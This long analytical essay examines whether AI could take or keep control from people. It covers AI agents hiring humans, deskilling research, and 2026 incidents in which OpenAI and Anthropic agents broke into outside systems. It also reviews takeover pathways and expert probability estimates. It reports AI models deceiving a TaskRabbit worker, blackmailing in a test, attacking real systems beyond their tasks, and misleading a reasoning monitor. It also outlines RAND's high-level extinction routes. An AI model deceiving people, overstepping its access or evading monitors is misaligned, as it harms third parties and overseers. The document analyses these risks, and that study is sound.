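An AI system would need human help most before robots could replace people, and it might get that help without enslaving anyone. Planned Obsolescence accepts that AI could take over and stay in control while still relying on people for important physical tasks. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an AI agent that hires a person gains that person's physical abilities, such as driving a car or carrying a parcel.

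RentAHuman, a website meant for AI agents to hire people, opened in February 2026. Software can post jobs on it without using a browser. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 listings two weeks later. About a third had been posted this way, though a person could have been behind any of them. The typical offer was $25 per worker. Some listings asked for fraudulent accounts or for someone to impersonate another person.

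The site did little to help workers find out who was employing them. It labelled 300 of the 303 requesters "human", including every one that had used a software channel. The listings still attracted more than 50,000 applications for about 12,000 places, few of which were filled. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, did the work and sent proof, but was never accepted or paid.

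YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, looked at the site again at the end of May. Of 779 tasks, 676 were labelled as coming from a human requester and only 72 from an agent or bot, so most of the demand on a site built for machine employers seems so far to come from people. Nearly half of the tasks involved doing something in the physical world. Two rival sites were almost empty.

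Luna, an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude, has had more authority over its workers. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the start-up Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and told it to open a shop in San Francisco and make a profit. The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?* reports that Luna posted a job advertisement within five minutes, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two people. Some applicants did not realise they were talking to AI. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) says that Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day and had to find an employee at the last minute.

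In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store* reports that Luna first suggested a formal warning and chose dismissal only after a staff member asked whether the worker was "really the right fit". The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* adds that people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Andon Labs legally employs the workers and guarantees their pay.

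Luna's case suggests that people will work for an AI if they need the money. One of the remaining employees told Time that the experience was "nauseating" but that he needed the work. Luna is a poor example of a machine ruling people, since it was a lenient manager and the shop had lost nearly $39,000 in five months.

AI systems have also used deception and threats in tests. In one that OpenAI described in 2023, its GPT-4 model asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. In experiments Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair to avoid being replaced. The researchers had designed the scenario to encourage blackmail, and no real person received a threat.

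These methods suit short jobs better than long ones. A courier can deliver a parcel without knowing what it is for, and $25 may be enough to keep him from asking. A chip factory needs thousands of trained people who work there for years, talk to one another and notice what they are making. An AI that controlled a legitimate company could hire them openly, and they would have no reason to refuse an ordinary job at good pay. If they found out what they were helping to build, the AI would have to persuade them to stay, replace them or pay guards to keep them working.

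## Whether people can take back control they have delegated

As long as people still run the power stations, chip factories and data centres that machines depend on, they can in principle stop those machines. In practice, somebody has to notice that something is wrong and work out what it is. That person needs the authority to step in and the skill to do the work another way. Everyone who relies on the machine also has to be able to cope with the disruption of stopping it.

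The Ukrainian electricity companies met these conditions in 2015. The blackout was obvious, crews could close the breakers by hand, and customers could manage until the power came back. A bank whose software gradually began approving too many risky loans would find it harder to take back control. The losses might not appear for years, and by then the staff who used to assess borrowers might have left.

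*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reviews several ways of describing loss of control. One, from the International AI Safety Report, distinguishes active loss, in which an AI system undermines human control, from passive loss, in which people stop meaningfully overseeing the system. Engineers have studied passive loss for decades because it can happen with quite simple machines.

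### The irony of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people who supervise a machine are often badly prepared to do its job. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where automatic controls do the routine work and a person takes over when something unusual happens.

An experienced operator can move such a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the controls may perform like a beginner again. Something is also likely to be wrong with the plant when the operator has to take over, which calls for more skill than usual.

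Operators who take over from an automated system also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the plant was running. Someone responding to a sudden alarm has to act without that preparation.

Faults are also hard to notice. Even highly motivated people can't watch attentively for a rare event for more than about half an hour, so plants need alarms, and someone has to notice if an alarm fails. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, just as a thermostat can hide a broken window by running the heating harder. By the time the controls can no longer compensate, the fault may be beyond anyone's control.

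Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or giving them regular practice on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies as well. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get little practice with real faults. She also worried that early automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have that experience.

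She thought the machine should shut itself down if stopping is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight can't do that. She concluded that nobody should build a plant where a failure could develop within seconds, no reliable automatic response existed, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Those operators had the skill to take over and wanted to, and only their managers' authority kept the automatic controls running. Her argument therefore doesn't show that automation must become irreversible. She identifies skills and habits that an employer has to pay to maintain, and an employer who automated to save money may not want to.

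### Approving what an agent does

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Developers and regulators often rely on a "human in the loop", a person who checks what the system does and can overrule it. With an agent, this is usually the person who asked for the work. The agent requests permission for certain steps, and the user has to judge each one while following a long, changing plan. After enough requests, people tend to approve them without reading closely.

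In a made-up example, a reviewer handles 200 requests a day, and one in 1,000 is harmful. She will see about one harmful request in a five-day week. If she approves everything, she will still be right 99.9% of the time, so she and her employer may not realise that she has stopped checking.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors among the requests. If the employer added four a day, it would soon find out how many the reviewer catches, and she would get practice at spotting them. They also suggest that reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, take breaks, and regularly do the underlying work without AI. They concede that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance that employers could misuse, and that users may dislike tools designed to slow them down.

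Poor checking could also affect later versions of an agent. If developers count each approval as a success and train on it, a tired reviewer rewards confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next version may then produce more of them, which would make careful checking even harder.

One objection is that people learned when to trust search engines and will learn the same about agents. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine gives people pages to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Their work is a position paper with no new data, and its claim that overseeing AI "degrades the overseer" depends on how much skill people lose.

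### How much skill people lose

The strongest evidence that AI use causes people to perform worse without it comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the first trial, people recruited online solved 12 fraction problems, and some of the participants had an AI assistant with the answers ready. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and the others solved 74%, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, which researchers would normally call small to medium.

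That first result probably overstates the effect. The researchers left out people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. AI users could solve three by copying, so the researchers dropped 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only six of the 191 with AI. In the second trial, they tested everyone's ability beforehand and analysed 585 people. The gap was smaller, at 71% against 77%, or 0.20 standard deviations.

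In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. These participants solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. Since participants chose how to use the assistant, the gap may partly reflect differences that already existed between them.

Each session lasted about 15 minutes, and the final problems followed immediately. The trials therefore show that people can gain less from practice when AI does it for them, but they are much weaker evidence that people lose skills built up over years.

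Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found that software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI did not finish significantly faster and scored 17% lower on a later quiz. But in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI gained about a quarter more from a learning session than students without it, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. AI access also made students more likely to break the rules on the first test, which complicates that result, but the later advantage suggests that some of the learning was real.

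The best-known evidence about experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that could become cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out growths. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

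A fall of six percentage points would matter a great deal to patients if the AI had caused it. But the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

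A larger Norwegian trial, published in June 2026, found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used it and 27.2% after they stopped using it. Less experienced doctors did better with the AI, but their performance without it did not change significantly.

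The trial can't rule out a moderate loss, because its margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors, and some of the less experienced ones did few examinations in the last phase. It also measured doctors after the AI had gone, whereas the Polish doctors were working at centres that still used it. Doctors who are used to having AI may look less carefully on days without it, and recover once they know it is gone for good. That would be a habit people could reverse fairly easily.

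None of these studies followed people for 15 to 20 years, the point after which human expertise can no longer recover in Sahoo's simulations. The studies support Bainbridge's concern about practice, but not the assumption that skill keeps declining until nobody can rebuild it.

### Letting a chatbot decide

Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. They instead call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

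The researchers studied 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, which they rated as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a severe case, the AI might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot, or a user might leave decisions in many parts of life to the AI.

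Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. The severe forms involving value judgements and actions were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations.

Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Some users sent AI-written messages to romantic partners unchanged. Others asked the AI whether a partner was abusive and accepted its answer without much thought.

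The researchers also looked for signs that harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and sometimes ended a relationship or confronted someone because of it. In 0.018%, they had acted on the AI's advice or used its wording in a way that did not fit their values, and often expressed regret afterwards. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret a message don't always return to tell the chatbot.

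Users often failed to notice that they were losing control. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had already adopted false beliefs, but those with signs that users regretted their actions were rated worse. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the model had changed, its users had changed, or different kinds of people were leaving ratings.

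An AI model did the rating, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these users would have reached the same false belief with a friend or a website. Because it examined each conversation separately, it also can't show whether a user who asked Claude about leaving her husband asked her sister the next day.

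The study can show even less about society, because it doesn't measure whether voters can change a policy, whether staff can overrule a company's software, or whether a government can do without its suppliers. Everyone in a country could have accurate beliefs and still be unable to restrain the firms that ran its tax office. Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than what they measured.

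### The break-ins of 2026

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents were looking for answers to a test when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days* relays a Reuters report that the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI did not connect it with its own agent until several days later. OpenAI said the report contained inaccuracies, which it did not identify, and that its security team had found unusual activity internally. If Reuters is right, the break-in ended before OpenAI knew its agent was responsible, so OpenAI can't have stopped it by recognising the agent and switching it off.

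OpenAI could have acted much earlier. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had appeared in the company's research environment more than two months before. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others, and its agents also got into other outside systems. OpenAI's August technical report set out a plan for containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

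On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. The models had wrongly been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation, the company found a set that its search had missed. These included a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

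The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised its target was real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually continued the attack. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abort its task.

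Anthropic first called the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, but later withdrew that judgement. It now says the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It adds that the models pursued only the tasks they were given, did not coordinate with other agents and did not try to hide what they had done.

Anthropic says its new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch such behaviour. Another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the systems as simulated. In a recreation of the test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. METR is investigating all four incidents under an initial eight-week agreement.

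### OpenAI's pause

In September one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet. This time the company contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and barred internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, less than a month after the pause began.

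OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had described several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

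### Whether control failed or people regained it

The delays in detection support the view that control failed. OpenAI missed signs for weeks, and Anthropic took about seven months to find one break-in. Both companies have more expertise than almost any ordinary business that uses agents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". By that standard, a developer has at least temporarily lost control of a model that attacks strangers for 10 hours or more without the developer noticing.

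The International AI Safety Report sets a stricter test, requiring AI systems to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". None of these incidents meets it, because the break-ins ended, the companies still had their models, and OpenAI could stop and restart training. Anthropic's models did not try to stay running or avoid oversight, so the incidents are not examples of the takeover MIRI fears.

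Both readings are reasonable, because the companies were much worse at noticing trouble than at stopping it. OpenAI responded better in September than in July, though one improvement is little evidence of lasting change. An agent that tried to hide would also be harder to find than those discovered so far. Anthropic extended its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar severity, which is somewhat reassuring. But it used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and the Mythos 5 case had already shown that a model's reasoning can mislead an AI reviewer.

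OpenAI's pause in training models is little guide to the harm of stopping a system that people depend on, because customers could keep using the models it had already released. The loss fell mainly on OpenAI, which could absorb it, and even so the company resumed training within weeks. If a government paused the software that pays its pensions, pensioners would complain within days.

Bainbridge's advice to run the plant by hand for part of each shift could help such a government prepare. If its pensions office processed one payment run a year without AI, it would learn how many people it needed and how long they took. The exercise would be expensive, and a finance minister might well object to paying people for work the software did better.

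## How far today's automation is from catastrophe, and what the probability estimates are worth

If the staff of a pensions office forget how to pay people without its software, many other things would still have to go wrong before humans lost the ability to govern themselves. People who predict a catastrophe often leave out some of these steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes "a notable lack of concrete, step-by-step processes" leading from current AI to a threat to humanity.

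In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki argue that each step needs its own evidence. For example, proof that AI can cause a blackout would not prove that the blackout would spread worldwide or that people could never restore power.

### Which steps have happened

The table applies that rule to the steps of a takeover. "Shown" means a step has happened outside a test, "partly shown" means it has happened only in tests, and "conjectured" means only arguments support it.

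| Step | Status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders hijack connected devices in huge numbers | Shown | Mirai and Kimwolf |
| Attackers do physical damage through software | Shown, on a limited scale | The Ukrainian blackouts, which people directed |
| AI agents break into outside systems that nobody told them to attack | Shown | The 2026 break-ins |
| AI copies itself between machines and keeps spreading | Partly shown | Laboratory experiments |
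| AI keeps power while people try to take it back | Conjectured | Scenarios |
| Machines maintain themselves without human workers | Conjectured | Conflicting forecasts |
| Everyone dies, or nearly everyone loses all influence | Conjectured | Scenarios |
| No survivors can ever regain that influence | Conjectured | Scenarios |

Only early steps toward catastrophe have happened so far. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. Axios adds that AI would have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The safety report came out in February, before it was known that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken into other organisations. Those break-ins are evidence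 of progress in reaching real-world systems, but not in resisting shutdown, because both companies could still switch their models off.

Gradual disempowerment has less dramatic steps. Companies and governments have certainly handed decisions to software. There is some evidence that people lose skills they stop using, but it comes from short studies with mixed results. The claims that institutions would stop serving people whose work they no longer needed, and that no later generation could change this, are still conjecture.

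### RAND's three ways to kill everyone

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined the risk of human extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the study and worked with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, and asked whether AI could cause it, not whether it would try.

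The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that a RAND team began with nuclear war and identified three ways AI might start one. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions, AI could deceive leaders with propaganda or false sensor data, or it could break into the control systems itself. Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the team expected some people to survive, because there are too few warheads to target everyone or contaminate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

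Engineered disease worried the team more. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. But some communities would isolate themselves, and AI would have to find and kill them after most of the people who kept its computers running were dead. The team could not rule out extinction by this route or say whether it was likely.

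The third case was deliberate heating of the planet, which the team called a true extinction threat. Ordinary climate change would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. According to Vermeer, a few hundred million tonnes of much more powerful greenhouse gases would leave nowhere habitable. That is less than the world's annual production of plastic, but far too much to make in a hidden workshop. In 2018 scientists measuring the atmosphere detected a much smaller release, about 13,000 tonnes a year of a banned gas, roughly five years after it began. The RAND team also found it unclear how AI would help.

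They concluded that AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the goal of doing so;
- control of key cyber-physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means of launching missiles;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it and did not notice what it was doing;
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. He thinks someone could plausibly build AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Connected equipment is mainly relevant to the second.

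RAND's finding that extinction would have to be intentional applies to the three existing dangers it studied. MIRI expects people to die as a side effect of other goals, mostly from self-copying industry that does not exist yet, so the two views do not necessarily conflict. RAND's argument does not cover future inventions, but it is good evidence that an accidental nuclear war would leave survivors.

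The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that publicises such dangers, argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND's study omits much of the case that humans could lose control of AI. It suggests that AI might manipulate the media so well that people never resisted, or steal money and hire people to do what it needed. The group calls RAND's conclusion overconfident, but accepts that its own alternative is speculative and that calculation could do little to settle the question. Its scenario helps explain how AI might gain power, but is less helpful in explaining how the last isolated communities would die, which is where RAND found the difficulty.

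### When a loss counts as permanent

Extinction is permanent, but people who have lost their influence might get it back. The Sienickis represent humanity's effective influence as a number from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). They do not calibrate this scale, so no one can use it to tell whether humanity is now at 0.6 or 0.9. They also leave open how to count influence held by only a few people.

The number measures only present influence. Suppose that two countries both score 0.2 because software makes most important decisions. One has kept officials who can do the work, and its voters can cancel the contracts. The other has no such officials and no elections, so its chances of recovery are much lower. Even fifty years without recovery would not prove that the second country was permanently disempowered. Someone would have to explain why it would never have a realistic way to recover.

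The Sienickis also separate existential outcomes that involve a worldwide catastrophe from those that do not. The total probability is

*P*(existential outcome) = *p* × (1 − *Q*) + *r*

where *p* is the chance of the catastrophe, *Q* is the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome if it happens, and *r* is the chance of a permanent outcome without any such catastrophe, for example through gradual disempowerment. Avoiding every permanent outcome means that people survive, keep or rebuild a workable civilisation, and keep or regain their influence.

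Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and the chance of avoiding permanent loss afterwards is 90%. The chance of a catastrophe that leads to permanent loss is then 1%. If the chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe is 3%, the total is 4%, and three-quarters of it comes from cases with no disaster for emergency services to respond to. The Sienickis give no estimates of their own. They think researchers can make more progress by measuring smaller things, such as how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour while they can still stop it.

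### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step. He considered only catastrophes that involve misaligned AI seeking power and happen by 2070. Each percentage below is his estimate of the chance of that step if all the earlier ones have happened.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best people at some powerful kind of work, such as science or military strategy, makes plans, and understands how power would help it: 65%.
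2. People have strong incentives to build such systems: 80%.
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
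6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Of 1,000 imagined futures, 650 would pass the first step, 520 the second, 208 the third, 135 the fourth, 54 the fifth and 51 the sixth. Multiplying the six probabilities gives exactly 0.051376, or about 5%.

Small changes to the inputs have a large effect. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps raises the result to 12%, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to just under 2%. Carlsmith's own tests gave results between about 1% and 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He called the numbers unstable and subjective, and said he gave them because vague phrases like "significant risk" would make disagreement harder to discuss.

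In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the separate steps. Faster progress in AI since then would be a reason to raise the first two figures. But raising both to 95% and leaving the others unchanged would bring the total to only 9%. Most of the remaining disagreement is therefore about whether developers can make such systems safe, whether people would respond to early failures, and whether a very expensive disaster would become permanent.

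The incidents of 2026 are far from the chain's later stages. The fourth step involves damage on the scale of $1 trillion, which Carlsmith compares to the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas. He expected smaller failures to serve as warnings first, and said people's response to them was one reason the step might not happen.

### Why a long chain can give too low a figure

Carlsmith's 5% is the chance that all six steps happen, but a catastrophe could happen without some of them. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive. He therefore treats 5% as a lower bound for the kind of catastrophe he discusses, and would add perhaps one or two percentage points. His estimate excludes catastrophes caused by people misusing AI. If there were three independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would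 be about 14%.

Steps can also be correlated. Suppose a company relies on two safety checks, each of which misses one dangerous action in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of dangerous actions will get past both. If both checks use the same AI model and always make the same mistakes, 20% will. Conditional probabilities account for this only if the forecaster imagines a world where the earlier steps have happened. A world in which AI has already done $1 trillion of damage probably has weak regulation or very capable AI, and either would make the next step more likely.

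Splitting a prediction into more steps can also lower the estimate, because people hesitate to call any step nearly certain. Ten steps at 90% each give only 35%. Carlsmith tried a shorter argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, because he already knew the longer version's answer and had tried to keep the two consistent.

In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, says he thinks Carlsmith's framing may bias estimates downwards because it focuses on how people could avoid a catastrophe, when they need to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. If reaching that state took five successes, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones, people would succeed only about a third of the time. Nate Soares of MIRI also thinks that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things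 to go right. His answer to Carlsmith's question was at least 77%, based on a much shorter chain of probabilities (85%, 95% and 95%).

This criticism explains why the format matters, but it does not show that the higher figure is right. A list of things that must go right can exaggerate danger just as easily, by leaving out chances to correct a mistake. Carlsmith also thought he might be overstating the danger, because specific stories about the future usually turn out to be wrong and most of the people he discussed this one with were already worried about it.

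### What the current estimates measure

Most current probability estimates do not come from an explicit chain of steps. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, supported a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that he also said the company was "trying its best".

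Alex Turner, whose 2021 mathematical work examined why many goals favour staying switched on, later worked at Google DeepMind. NDTV Profit (2026) reports his higher estimate for a broader event, about a one-in-three chance that advanced AI will cause extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation. He called this an intuitive assessment based on his experience, not the output of a formal model. The report mentions no time limit.

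Surveys give a wider range of opinion, but the people who answer may not be typical. In February 2026, the organisers of one event asked attendees about existential risk, and 59 let them publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%, so some gave much higher figures than most. People who attend such an event probably worry more about existential risk than other experts do.

In a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues found a median estimate of 5% for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. A different group of respondents, asked specifically about people's inability to control AI causing the same outcome, gave a median of 10%. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so either the wording or the difference between the groups affected the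 answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute obtained much lower figures in a 2022 tournament that included superforecasters, people with good records on shorter-term questions. The superforecasters and the AI experts debated for months without coming much closer to agreement.

| Who | Event | Period | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | Human extinction from AI | Ten years | Over 10% | Personal judgement |
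| Turner, 2026 | Extinction or catastrophic derailment of civilisation from AI | Not stated | About 33% | Intuition from research experience |
| Event attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no cause specified | Before 2100 | Median 25% | 59 published answers |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment from AI | 100 years | Median 5% | Large survey |
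| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | By 2100 | Median 3% | Forecasting tournament |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% | Same tournament |

The older surveys are weak evidence of how experts see the agents of 2026. There is also reason not to trust the tournament's superforecasters too much. They gave AI about a 2% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it about 9%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. That suggests both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about what powerful AI would do to people.

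### Why averaging them would mislead

Hubinger's 10% and Turner's 33% are probabilities of different events, so their average, about 22%, is not the probability of any particular event. Hubinger's estimate is for extinction within ten years, while Turner's includes disasters that people survive and has no stated deadline, so one person could consistently hold both views.

Converting the figures to the same period requires assumptions that the forecasters have not supplied. If a 10% chance per decade stayed constant for seven decades, the total risk would be about 52%. If nearly all the danger came in the next ten years, the total would stay close to 10%. Converting an estimate of extinction into one of disempowerment would also require guessing how often people survive a takeover.

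Some statements cannot be averaged because they are conditional. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better alignment, and says most people could then die. Turning that into an overall probability would require estimating how likely developers are to build it without better alignment. Axios also lists Dario Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could cover anything from a terrible war to extinction.

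Even if everyone were asked the same question, someone would still have to decide whose answers to count. Six colleagues who read and discuss the same essays do not provide six independent estimates. An airline can estimate the chance of a crash from millions of flights, but there is no such record for superintelligence. Axios explains that inside an AI company, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The figure still has meaning, because someone who sincerely says 10% thinks the danger is serious enough to justify costly precautions. Someone who says 0.38% may still support less costly ones.

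None of these figures measures the risk from connected devices alone. RAND has published a scenario in which AI controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies, but it describes what could happen, not how likely it is. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, but says that existing safety practices for cyber-physical systems could reduce the danger.

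Such connections might matter at the fifth step of Carlsmith's chain. If keeping AI out of power grids, factories and robots lowered the probability at that step from 40% to 30%, his total would fall from 5.1% to 3.9%. The 30% is invented, because none of the estimates in the table shows how much of the risk from AI depends on connected machinery.

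## How the concern is worded and what the wording does

Most people encounter the idea in an article, a headline or a petition rather than in Carlsmith's six steps or RAND's study of extinction. These shorter accounts describe a long chain of events in a few words, and those words influence which steps people think about and what they want done.

### Balkam's thermostats

In 2015 the World Economic Forum's website published *What happens when the Internet of Things becomes artificially intelligent?* by Stephen Balkam, the founder of the Family Online Safety Institute. He began with three famous warnings. Stephen Hawking had said AI could end the human race, Elon Musk had called it humanity's "biggest existential threat", and Bill Gates was worried about machines too intelligent to control. Balkam then turned to thermostats, Wi-Fi washing machines and cars that park themselves, and asked whether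 computers would one day "send out hostile orders to the chips" in everyday objects.

The three men were worried about AI far more capable than the software in a washing machine. To connect their warnings to household devices, Balkam would have had to explain why a computer would have hostile aims, how it would get into the devices, and what it could do with them. Instead he asked whether the Internet might become conscious, and ended by suggesting that "perhaps we shouldn't be so alarmed".

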